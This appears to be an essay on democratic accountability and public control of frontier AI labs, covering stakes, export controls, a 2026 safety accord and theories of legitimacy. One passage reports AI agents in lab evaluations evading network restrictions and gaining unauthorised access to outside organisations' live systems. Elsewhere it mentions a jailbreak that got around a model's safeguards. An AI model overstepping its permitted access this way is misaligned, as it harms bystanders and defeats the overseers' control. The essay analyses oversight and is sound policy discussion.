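# Democratic accountability and political capture in publicly controlled frontier AI

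## What public control of frontier AI can mean

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, together with the work of building it. Private companies do almost all of that work. In the United States, the leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) estimates that Chinese firms and makers of free, openly published models trail them by a few months. Public control is the power of a government, or of several governments acting together, to decide what a frontier developer builds, releases or withholds. Owning shares in the developer is neither necessary nor sufficient for that power.

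The argument for public control begins with a promise that OpenAI, and later Anthropic, made about themselves. According to security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders, who are critics of both companies, the labs came from developers who feared that firms like Google and Meta would steer AI towards catastrophic results, and who told the public to trust their own labs instead. Their stated safety mission was to keep advanced AI from causing large-scale harm, including by holding back a model when needed. They reasoned that if somebody is going to build the technology anyway, careful people should build it first. This belief is convenient for a company because it justifies building the technology. It also works only if the careful people stay careful once they have investors, and Schneier and Sanders think that market incentives captured both labs.

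In 2026 public control of frontier AI became an ordinary political issue. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed in June to sell shares to the public, and investors valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion that year. Polls turned negative. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) cites an AP-NORC survey in which 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, and a Quinnipiac poll in which about 73% of voters opposed data centres in their own communities. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, S. Yash Kalash (2026), a fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, sees a crisis of legitimacy because AI companies want societies to trust them with systems that may shape courts, schools and national security, although nobody elected the people who run these companies.

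### Ownership and control

Ownership of a company is a claim on its profits and value, and control is the power to decide what it does. Ordinary shares provide both because they carry votes, but a contract can separate them. Non-voting shares give a government a financial claim without control, while a "golden share" gives it some control without the financial claim. In 2025 the US government acquired a golden share in U.S. Steel that lets it veto some corporate decisions, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

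The table lists forms of public involvement from the lightest formal claim to the heaviest, but actual control does not rise evenly in that order. A government that can block a release has more say over a dangerous model than one that holds a tenth of the developer's shares.

| Form | What the government decides | What the developer still decides | Does the government own shares? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
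| Voluntary accord | Which promises to ask for | Whether and how to keep them | No |
| Procurement | What it buys, and on what terms | What it builds and sells to everyone else | No |
| Power to delay or block | Whether a model may go out, and to whom | What it builds, and how | Not necessarily |
| Minority stake | Whatever the shares' votes or board seats allow, which may be nothing | Nearly everything | Yes, under half |
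| Majority ownership | Who sits on the board, and so the strategy | Daily management | Yes, over half |
| State-run laboratory | Budget, leadership, research aims, releases | Whatever the government delegates to staff | Wholly |

### Promises and contracts

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed the voluntary accord now in force on the safety of what Trump prefers to call "super intelligence" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The National lists four commitments: robust internal controls to monitor models during training, an internal team with the power to check that those controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee to oversee the team and receive its reports. The White House described the accord as morally binding, which in practice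 means that no court can enforce it.

The accord now has deadlines. Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates they agreed. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for controls that, among other things, keep models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they "will aim" to have an independent committee of the board meet by then to review compliance. Each company picks its own auditor, writes its own standards and has a committee of its own board judge the result. The government's role is to set deadlines and embarrass companies that miss them.

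The companies are comfortable with this arrangement. Endorsing democratic institutions commits them to little while the rules remain optional. When Trump signed an earlier executive order on frontier models in June, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Anthropic and Google also welcomed the order.

Procurement gives a government firmer control because contracts are binding. An agency that buys AI can specify how the model behaves in its own offices, demand tests before it pays, and switch suppliers. Its leverage depends on its share of the developer's sales, and a company that doesn't need the contract can refuse the terms. However, a government can do more than stop buying. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a treatment Washington typically reserves for foreign adversaries (Axios,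 2026).

### Stopping a release

The clearest case of public control so far did not involve public ownership. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on them, and Anthropic abruptly switched both off. The department cited the risk of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a trusted partner of the government, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but complied. The suspension also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees.

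The standoff lasted nearly three weeks. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the US government first let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some "trusted" US organisations, then lifted the controls altogether on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Neither side explained what had changed technically.

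So the government can take a frontier model off the market quickly with existing powers. It is much harder to judge whether it used them well in June, because neither party published the reasoning. An outsider cannot tell whether the flaw justified the order, or whether a real fix justified lifting it. Critics argued that the shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up, but the public cannot weigh that drawback without knowing what the danger was.

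The government treated OpenAI more mildly in the same month, asking it to hold back the full public launch of its model GPT-5.6. The company complied, limiting access to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on X that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." The company said such oversight "should not become the long-term default". OpenAI could formally have declined the request, but it came while an order was keeping a direct rival's best models offline, and OpenAI was probably aware of that when it complied.

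The power to block lets a government hold back an existing model, but it does not let the government make a developer spend more on safety research, train a different model, or slow down before a training run begins. In the Anthropic case, the order also came after launch, when users already had access. Anyone who wants elected governments to steer frontier AI, rather than occasionally stop it, has to consider public ownership or a public laboratory.

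### Buying in

The usual precedent is Intel, the American chipmaker. In August 2025 the US government bought 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion, without taking a seat on its board. The investment did very well. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* put the stake's value as high as $61 billion before a selloff cut it to roughly $41 billion. But the stake gave the government almost no control over the company, at least formally.

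Days before the Intel deal was announced, Trump had called for the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Trump said he then suggested to Tan that Intel give the government a tenth of the company, and that Tan agreed. The president evidently had leverage over Intel before the government held any shares. That leverage did not depend on Congress either. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, told CBS News that the administration had built its whole portfolio of stakes, 41 companies by Cato's count, without legislation.

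The first suggestion to apply the idea to AI developers came from one of them. In early 2025, Altman pitched Trump on handing over shares in OpenAI, according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, citing the Financial Times, that by July 2026 Altman was floating a plan for the leading AI companies each to give 5% of their equity to a US sovereign fund. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

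Trump has encouraged talk of government stakes in AI companies without committing himself. In June he told reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution," which Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, interpreted as support for stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the AI company Musk founded. In an interview with TIME on 28 September, he said he would not nationalise the frontier labs. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). By November he was also musing about a stake in Nvidia.

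A 5% stake would probably not give the public any control, and it could weaken the control the public already has. Even a small holding gives a government a financial reason to help the company grow, since 2% of a $3 trillion company is $60 billion (Axios, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, 2026). Kalash worries that part-ownership could make officials reluctant to investigate an AI company, and that companies may see a small public stake as cheap political protection. He proposes putting the shares in a separate public fund, away from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, and capping or suspending the shares' voting rights. That would deal with much of the conflict of interest, but it would also make the stake useless for deciding what the company releases. Kalash intends this, since he does not want ministers editing models.

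Anthropic's own plan is a step further from public control. In October 2026 the company announced it would commit 5% of its shares to a "public benefit fund", with a further 2% at the board's discretion for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Shareholders must approve the plan. The fund would be an entity within the company. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* noted that the companies had not settled who would choose the beneficiaries of such schemes. Some of the money might reach the public, but the public would have no vote on how it is distributed or on the models.

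Senator Bernie Sanders wants a far larger share. In June he proposed a one-time 50% tax on the top AI companies, payable in stock, to give the public a "direct ownership stake"; industry advocates of a public fund had been talking of 1 to 5%, as Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI czar, called the proposal a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation, according to Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026). Public control would depend more on the class of shares than on the percentage. If the tax transferred half of each company, the public would be just short of a majority. With full voting rights, it could block any shareholder resolution and would need only one other shareholder's support to pass one. Without voting rights, its stake would resemble the Intel deal on a much larger scale.

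No government holds a majority of any of the six companies that signed the accord, so the effect of government majority ownership on a frontier developer is untested. In principle, the government would choose the directors, who would choose the chief executive, and the company would continue to sell products. It would still face pressure to earn revenue, but that pressure would come from the government as its majority owner.

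### A laboratory that the state runs

Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) argue that the United States should take over OpenAI and Anthropic and turn them into public agencies if financial markets conclude that the companies cannot earn a growing return. The government would let the shareholders take the losses. They would split each company in two. Public managers would run the research and product side much like the existing national laboratories, with oversight from Congress. The data centres would become something like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and strictly regulated prices. Researchers' pay would fall to civil service levels, and those who objected could leave.

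The condition is demanding, and it had not been met by October, when Anthropic was preparing one of the largest share offerings ever. Even if it were met, a government that takes over only the companies the market has rejected does not thereby control the frontier, because stronger rivals may still be in business and, as the two writers concede, may still pay more. The running costs would also be heavy. Anthropic's recent funding round raised $65 billion, about a third of the $200 billion that, by their figure, Congress manages for all research.

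The plan is also in tension with a safety mission. Schneier and Sanders want public models to be open, transparent and useful, free of advertising and trained on properly licensed data. They would limit training runs according to cost and public benefit, which might slow the race, and they dismiss artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could replace people in all areas, as a fanciful goal. These are reasonable aims for a public service, but a safety mission sometimes requires withholding a model, and a laboratory with a duty to be open could find that hard. If "open" means letting anyone download the model, nobody can recall it afterwards.

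Switzerland, Spain and Singapore run public AI laboratories, according to Schneier and Sanders, who add that these three countries, along with Germany and Australia, have national supercomputing centres where the public can use AI models. They do not compare any of these models with the leading private ones, and the competitors they place a few months behind the frontier are Chinese firms and open-source developers. The examples show that a government can build and serve a model, but not that it can do so at the frontier, where the danger and expense are greatest.

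### Where matters stood in December 2026

Some writers say that "soft nationalisation" is under way, meaning that the state is gradually gaining power over AI companies without formally seizing any. Kalash does not use the phrase but makes the broadest version of the argument. He argues that nationalisation starts with equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts, export controls, the allocation of computing power and national-security vetoes, and that by this definition it has already begun. He cites India, where the government may take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam in return for public support, as well as Europe, the Gulf and China.

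The definition is too broad to be of much use, since it would cover nearly any strategic industry that takes public money. A narrower test is whether the government can change what a developer builds, releases or withholds. The June export order clearly meets this test. The Intel purchase does not, and a non-voting 5% stake in OpenAI would not either. By this test, the United States has acquired real but sporadic control over frontier AI. The executive branch holds almost all of that control, and very little of it comes from ownership.

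What comes next depends partly on the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. It has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation. Counted from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027, a day after the accord's last deadline. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the force's reported charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to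 bypass safeguards. That would be a modest step from promises towards legal duties. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the effort lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and her party will control both chambers from January.

Should bodies that answer to elected governments build the most advanced AI systems? Which distorts a safety mission more, politics or the need for product revenue?

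## The case for elected control: legitimacy and accountability

Supporters of public control object that nobody chose the private labs and nobody can make them answer for what they do. The first objection concerns legitimacy, which is the right to exercise power over people, as distinct from the ability to do so. The second concerns accountability, a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum that can question it and impose consequences. An institution can have one without the other. An elected president who classifies everything has a mandate but explains little, while a company under strict supervision may explain a great deal without anyone having voted for it.

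### Consent and results

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) asked what could give people a moral duty to obey a government decision they dislike. He took two answers from Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy, or rule by consent, requires decisions to express the real preferences of the people they bind. Output legitimacy, or rule by results, requires decisions to serve the common interest, especially by solving problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot.

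Both answers are incomplete. A majority can vote to persecute a minority, so Scharpf thinks consent justifies majority rule only where voters care to some degree about the people they outvote. Results are also an unreliable justification, because officials may use their powers to benefit themselves and their clients. Constitutional rights, independent courts and elections exist partly to prevent this. Elections therefore both express consent and put officials who stop working for the public at risk of losing office.

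OpenAI and Anthropic first justified themselves by results, arguing that careful people should build the technology before careless people do. Even if they had kept every promise, the public would have benefited without having agreed to anything. A state laboratory starts with more public consent, but it still has to produce good results. If an elected government released a dangerous model because voters demanded it, the decision would have public consent but would still betray the safety mission.

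*Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds a category of legitimacy called throughput, meaning how efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation a government is between the vote and the result. Throughput matters a lot for a secretive and technical organisation, and accountability is the part of it with the clearest test.

### A test for accountability

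That test comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), in which the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens complained that the word had become a dustbin for good intentions. Under his narrow definition, an actor is accountable to a forum when it must explain and justify its conduct to that forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences need only be possible. They can be informal, such as bad publicity, and a body other than the forum can impose them, as when parliament punishes a failure that an ombudsman has exposed.

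This definition excludes several things that are often called accountability. Publishing a safety report is transparency, which helps a forum judge an actor but doesn't create a forum. Consulting the public before a decision is participation, because the public isn't judging something the actor has done. But Bovens accepts informal and even self-imposed obligations, so the White House accord of September 2026 narrowly qualifies. Officials can question its signatories and embarrass any that miss a deadline.

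Accountability in this sense also looks backwards. The actor explains a decision after making it, so accountability affects the decision only if the actor expects hard questions and adjusts. That is a serious weakness when a mistake is irreversible. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a stricter standard for the people in charge of frontier AI. Under its definition, control exists only if identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it while stopping still makes a difference, and if those people answer for failing to do so. A state laboratory could satisfy Bovens's definition of accountability by fully explaining a disaster to Congress, but that explanation alone would not meet this definition of control.

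### The argument and its defenders

The case for elected control is easiest to check as a list of premises:

1. Decisions about frontier AI exercise power over people who never agreed to them.
2. Power of that kind needs authorisation from those people and must be answerable to them.
3. Elected governments can provide both.
4. Private labs cannot.

Therefore bodies that answer to elected governments should make the decisions. Even if every premise is true, this shows only who should have the final say. A government can decide whether a model is released without employing anyone who trained it, so the argument doesn't show that the state should build the models.

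The most ambitious defence appears in *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note from Forethought, the research group where the philosopher William MacAskill works. It concerns the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Somebody has to decide what instructions the AGI follows, and by default that will be whoever governs the project. If AI then speeds up AI research enough, the project could soon have superintelligence and an enormous lead over everyone else. It might automate most of the economy, disarm rival militaries and prevent anyone else from catching up, which would make its governing board in effect a world government.

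Nobody designed or tested corporate governance for that kind of power. If the AI obeys the chief executive, the likely result is autocracy. If it obeys the company's formal structure, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or start ignoring it. Even if the structure held, the largest shareholders, a tiny part of society, would rule. Forethought, by contrast, describes democratic governance as the best approach to political power that anyone has tried. It also expects a government to step in eventually, so starting with private control would only mean a rushed state takeover.

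Forethought says it holds these implications weakly. It claims only that the world-government scenario makes a government-led project more desirable, not that such a project is best overall. The argument also depends on a fast, sustained and concentrated acceleration that nobody has observed.

However, Forethought also considers a private company the least likely of the possible builders to become a de facto world government, because the company's own government has far more hard power and can watch and seize it. A state project has no such superior. Other countries might restrain it with threats, but that is a cruder check. So on Forethought's own reasoning, moving the project into government improves its governance but weakens the external check on it. Forethought therefore also wants several governments involved, so that if one turns authoritarian the others can resist.

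The law professor Ganesh Sitaraman and the former White House official Alex Pascal make a more modest proposal in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024). They argue that the US government should own and run data centres and models alongside private ones, and regulate the private industry like a public utility. They expect public AI to get more scrutiny from Congress, courts and the media. If AI poses extreme risks, they would rather have public employees encounter those risks first, because companies have reasons to release early and the government has decades of practice in guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples. They concede that the government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk, and they ask for strict privacy rules and independent oversight.

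*Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, presents a public model as a counterbalance to corporate AI, much as a public postal service exists beside private couriers. The government would dictate design decisions in training and deployment, and political oversight of those decisions can "in principle" produce more democratic outcomes than an unregulated market. The qualification matters because the essay assumes a transparent and accountable agency, and whether a state would create one is disputed.

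Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, make the bolder claim that public AI has an enforceable form of democratic input built in, although this could range from a public hearing to a plain vote, depending on the country. Their better argument is that a government building models learns things an outside regulator does not, and so becomes better at regulating. This partly fills the gap between having the final say over the systems and building them.

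These proposals leave private labs in business. A public option gives people an alternative, but it does nothing about the power OpenAI's or Google's decisions have over people who use neither company's products. Only the regulatory half of Sitaraman and Pascal's plan addresses that power. None of these writers argues that the state should be the sole builder of frontier AI.

### Power over people who never agreed

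Scharpf reserves governing authority for bodies that make binding decisions, carry them out with resources taken from their members and enforce them by coercion. An AI company can do none of this, so it does not command anyone. Its users accept terms of service and can leave. If "power" meant command, the first premise would be false.

It is true for bystanders, though, and there were unusually clear examples in 2026. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions between May and July and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then scanned roughly 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and eventually found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' live systems. The harm happened during testing, so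 the victims hadn't signed up for a product.

Still, many private activities, such as driving and chemical manufacturing, harm bystanders, and the usual remedy is liability, licensing and inspection rather than state operation. The second premise, that such power needs authorisation from the people it affects, is most plausible when the possible harm is very large or irreversible. Publishing a dangerous model for anyone to download meets that condition. Choosing a chatbot's tone or subscription price does not, and a public body would gain little legitimacy by deciding these things too.

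David McGarry (2026), in *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*, written for a US taxpayers' advocacy group, would put much less of AI under elected control. He points out that people disagree, that a 50.1% majority may want something only briefly, and that markets and civil society let people make different choices from one another. This is a good argument about most uses of AI, but it is weaker against catastrophic risk, because nobody can opt out of a large-scale disaster caused by one lab's model.

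The harder problem for the second premise is that a government's decisions also affect people who cannot vote for it. Scharpf uses the example of the German central bank, whose interest rates could put people out of work in France. German voters had authorised the bank, in a sense, but French voters had not and would not have. An American state laboratory would have the same problem with most of the world. About 4% of humanity lives in the United States, so if legitimacy requires authorisation from everyone a decision seriously affects, the laboratory would lack legitimacy for the other 96%. It would still be more legitimate than a private lab, which no electorate has authorised, but by less than the slogan of democratic control suggests.

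A state project might even be worse for foreigners. The US government's export order of June 2026 suspended access to Anthropic's best models for foreign customers and the company's foreign staff, and a government answers to voters who may approve of such an order. Forethought worries that countries left out of a project that could become a world government would take drastic action, such as stealing the model, cutting corners on safety to catch up, or attacking. A company can also frighten foreign governments, but a state with an army probably frightens them more.

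An international project is the obvious solution, but it may struggle to make decisions that all its members accept. Scharpf doubts that majority rule can work among people who don't think of themselves as a group, because people who lose a vote accept the result only if they trust those who win it. If every government has a veto instead, the project may be unable to decide anything. Forethought proposes an interim coalition of democracies with fixed, weighted votes and a binding agreement to renegotiate after some years. It would fix the weights so that no country could outvote the others by using new technology to multiply its population, possibly with digital citizens. But it admits that fixed weights could become very disproportionate over time.

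Forethought justifies leaving out the non-democracies by comparing orders of magnitude. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion is a gain of only about one. This comparison assumes that every citizen of a member country is represented. It also gives almost no weight to including people outside the coalition, such as Nigerians and Brazilians, which is odd for an argument that starts from people's right to a say.

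Future people have no vote under any of these arrangements. Forethought argues that global democracy would therefore add little, since most beings with moral status are not alive yet, and notes that animals and digital minds are also unrepresented. The same fact limits the case for elected control. Elections cannot give a government input legitimacy with respect to future generations, so it can only claim to produce good results for them, as a private lab with a safety mission also can. Governments may well produce better results for future generations, but not because they were elected.

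### Whom the labs already answer to

The fourth premise is that private labs cannot provide authorisation or answerability. They clearly lack authorisation, but answerability is more complicated because companies answer to many forums. The table applies Bovens's relation to each forum.

| Forum | Can it make a lab explain itself? | What can it do to the lab? | What does it judge? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
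| Courts | Yes, once there is a case | Award damages, order changes | Whether the lab broke the law |
| Government departments | Where the law gives them the power | Fine it, or block a model | Whatever the law covers, which may include safety |
| Investors | Yes, through the board | Replace directors, withhold money | Mostly the return on their money |
| Customers | Large ones can, by contract | Leave | Usefulness and price |
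| Outside evaluators | As far as the lab allows | Warn and, if allowed, publish | Safety |

Courts supply all of Bovens's elements of accountability. He calls legal accountability the least ambiguous type because judges apply detailed standards. Courts are therefore little help where no such standards exist, and they usually act after the damage is done. Copyright law covers the suits that authors and newspapers have brought against OpenAI over its use of their work, but judges have no equally settled body of law for deciding how much risk of catastrophe a lab may take.

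Investors also have a complete accountability relation with the lab, at least on paper, and it is probably the one that affects the lab most. But more accountability is better only if the forum cares about the right outcome, and investors would be judging the wrong one. An investor who asks why the company delayed a model is holding it to account in every one of Bovens's senses, but may also be pushing it away from its safety mission.

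In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, citing bank supervision as a model, and OpenAI made the same commitment. But Rosenbacke and colleagues write that these evaluators, unlike bank supervisors, have no funding independent of the company they oversee, no established steps from question to warning to order, and no power to take the last step. They conclude that at most labs, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

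That is right about evaluators but too strong about outsiders in general, as the Commerce Department's export order in June showed. But the department did not disclose its reasoning, so nobody else could assess its decision. Regulators can also fail to use their powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that the Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023.

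The word "cannot" in the fourth premise is therefore too strong. The labs lack a forum that represents the people at risk, can see what evaluators see, and can stop a model before release. A law could create one, and if answerability were the only goal, a regulator with real powers might do as well as a public laboratory.

A state laboratory might even do better, because it connects powers that are now separate. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, with nothing connecting them. A state laboratory puts all three under one government. But accountability, in Bovens's sense, requires the actor to be separate from the forum that questions it. If the government builds the model, someone else has to question the government, and the obvious candidates are the legislature, the courts, the press and, eventually,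 the voters.

### Down the chain of delegation

The third premise, the weakest of the four, relies on these bodies. Bovens describes political accountability as a chain of delegation. In a parliamentary system, voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate to ministers, who delegate to civil servants or more or less independent agencies. Accountability runs back up the chain, with each party explaining itself to the one above. In the United States, voters choose Congress and the president separately, but the principle is similar. For a federal AI laboratory, the chain would run from voters to Congress and the president, then to a department, a laboratory director and the staff.

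Suppose the laboratory is deciding whether to release a model that might help people make weapons. The staff know most about the danger, and the director has to work out which of their warnings matter. That is difficult even inside one organisation. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood what it meant until an audit in July. These people worked for the company and had full access, so officials a few steps removed from the staff would probably need longer.

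If the decision goes wrong, it may be hard to find out who made it. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Many officials work on a policy, and those who shaped it have often left by the time it fails. Governments usually have whoever is at the top take the blame. This is convenient for the body holding the government to account, although the person who resigns may have known nothing about the decision. Holding each official responsible for their own part is fairer, but an outsider can rarely establish who did what.

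Public ownership can also remove a way of holding an organization accountable. In 2007 most Western countries accepted criminal liability for corporate bodies, but Bovens found that most European countries exempted public bodies from it to some extent, and that only Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted it for both central and local government. A company that became a government agency could therefore face less risk of prosecution.

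In the United States the chain might also include a contractor. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, a point-by-point reply to Sitaraman and Pascal on his personal blog, Glenn Lockwood notes that contractors run national laboratories such as Oak Ridge and have long worked with the technology industry. Lockwood, who does not claim to be an expert in AI or policy, thinks this partnership works well. But a contractor is another party with its own interests between the department and the scientists, and a frontier laboratory on the national-laboratory model would probably have one.

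At the next level up, the department and Congress lack technical knowledge. Nicholas Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes a capability-accountability trap, in which governments need experts to manage complex technology, but the more expert an agency becomes, the less its overseers understand it. Courts and legislatures have responded by checking procedure, such as whether the agency kept records and gave reasons, more often than whether it was right. Caputo's example is a recent US air-pollution standard, where changing one number took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. Regulators had decades of science to support that number, but they have no comparable evidence on the danger posed by a new AI model.

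A government could reduce some of this ignorance by hiring. Sitaraman and Pascal expect a more affordable, mission-driven staff who could build public systems and judge private ones. Lockwood finds this absurd, because leading AI companies pay far more than taxpayers would tolerate. He is surely right about the pay of the best researchers. However, checking a model may take fewer people than building one, and his objection applies more to a state frontier laboratory than to a small team that advises Congress.

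Caputo hopes AI can help by letting judges and legislators query huge technical records at little expense. He believes a basic version could work with current tools if agencies test and monitor them. The remedy would be awkward here, because Congress could end up relying on the state laboratory's own models to check whether the laboratory was behaving properly.

Secrecy weakens every link in the chain of accountability, but a safety mission requires some secrecy. Sitaraman and Pascal count on Congress, the courts and the media for oversight, yet they want the government to handle the riskiest systems in a closed, classified facility. A congressional committee can question a director behind closed doors, so the director remains accountable to the committee in Bovens's sense. But voters cannot hear the answers, so they cannot tell whether the committee did its job. Vincent and colleagues concede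 that transparency can conflict with safety, and suggest public auditing and different degrees of openness.

Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a more precise proposal, in which governments could classify the content of a decision record but never its existence, and legislatures would make this a condition of the budget. Citizens would then know that a named person had approved a dangerous step, and that others had objected, without learning how the model works. This would help a good deal, but voters would still have to judge the decision without the evidence.

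On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president, overruling a ninety-year-old precedent. Caputo reads the decision as an attempt to restore accountability by making it obvious who is responsible. If a president can fire whoever runs the laboratory, voters know whom to blame. He thinks the problem is real but the Court's remedy weakens expertise. For a laboratory, it would also mean that the president could fire a director for refusing to release a dangerous model.

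McGarry's strongest objection applies to this link. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company had objected to the use of its AI for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. McGarry argues that particular officials did this for their own reasons, not "we", and that holding office does not turn them into the American people. Bovens would answer that officials need not be the people, as long as they must explain themselves to somebody who represents them. But the episode shows a drawback of public ownership, because Anthropic could refuse as a separate organisation, whereas anyone refusing in a state laboratory would have been a government employee.

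### What voters can judge

Voters have one vote every few years for everything the government does. Somebody who dislikes the laboratory's decisions but agrees with the government on taxes, immigration and health care will probably vote for it anyway. Economists call this bundling, and it can change policy. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate compared American states that elect their utility regulators with states where politicians appoint them, and found lower electricity prices where voters choose. They argue that a separate election makes candidates attend to the one issue, while in states with appointed regulators, regulation rarely affects how people vote for governor. This suggests electing the head of an AI laboratory, but that might be a bad idea, because voters who want cheap electricity may also want powerful AI that is cheap and available now.

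Voters also have to judge performance. According to the theory of retrospective voting, they can do this without any knowledge of policy. They need only a sense of whether things have gone well, and they can dismiss a government that has failed. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels dispute this theory in *Democracy for Realists* (2016), arguing that voters punish leaders for things no leader controls. Their best-known case is a series of shark attacks off New Jersey in July 1916. They estimate that the attacks reduced Woodrow Wilson's vote that November by about three percentage points in the beach counties. They also found that incumbents lose votes after droughts and floods, and that voters give too much weight to the economy in the months just before an election.

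The shark result has not held up well. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall found no systematic effect of fatal shark attacks on more than a century of American elections. They also showed that the New Jersey estimate depends on which counties are compared. Achen and Bartels defended their finding, but one summer in one state is weak evidence for a claim about voters in general. Scott Ashworth, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg raised a deeper objection that also applies to the droughts and floods. Voters can learn from a disaster how well the government had prepared, so even a rational voter may think worse of the incumbent afterwards.

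This second reply is partly reassuring about AI. If a state laboratory caused a visible catastrophe, voters could reasonably draw conclusions about its management, and fear of that verdict would give politicians a reason to be careful. But a safety mission depends most on decisions to hold back dangerous models, which are harder for voters to judge. When a laboratory holds back a model and nothing happens, voters see a delay and an expense. They cannot tell whether the decision was wise or timid, and secrecy would keep them from finding out. Nobody has yet fought an election over a public frontier laboratory, so this is all an extrapolation from other policies.

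### Whom the public trusts

Surveys can show whether people would welcome elected control of AI, though not who has a right to govern it. Americans seem lukewarm. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults, conducted in August 2024 and published in April 2025, 62% said they had not too much or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. For US companies developing and using AI responsibly, the figure was 59%. Americans seem to distrust both, and the three-point difference means little, particularly as the questions concern different tasks.

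In the spring of 2025, Pew asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the median country, 55% did and 32% did not, compared with 44% and 47% in the United States, where most of the frontier labs are. The 2026 polls by AP-NORC and Quinnipiac found Americans worried about the speed of AI and hostile to local data centres, but did not measure trust in either party.

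None of these questions was about whether the government should build AI. A person can want officials to inspect the labs and still strongly oppose officials running one. Respondents may also have different ideas of good government. Forethought cites a survey in 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. Even in the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project, whose people's consent the project would claim, the figure was 31%.

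## Political capture and how it works

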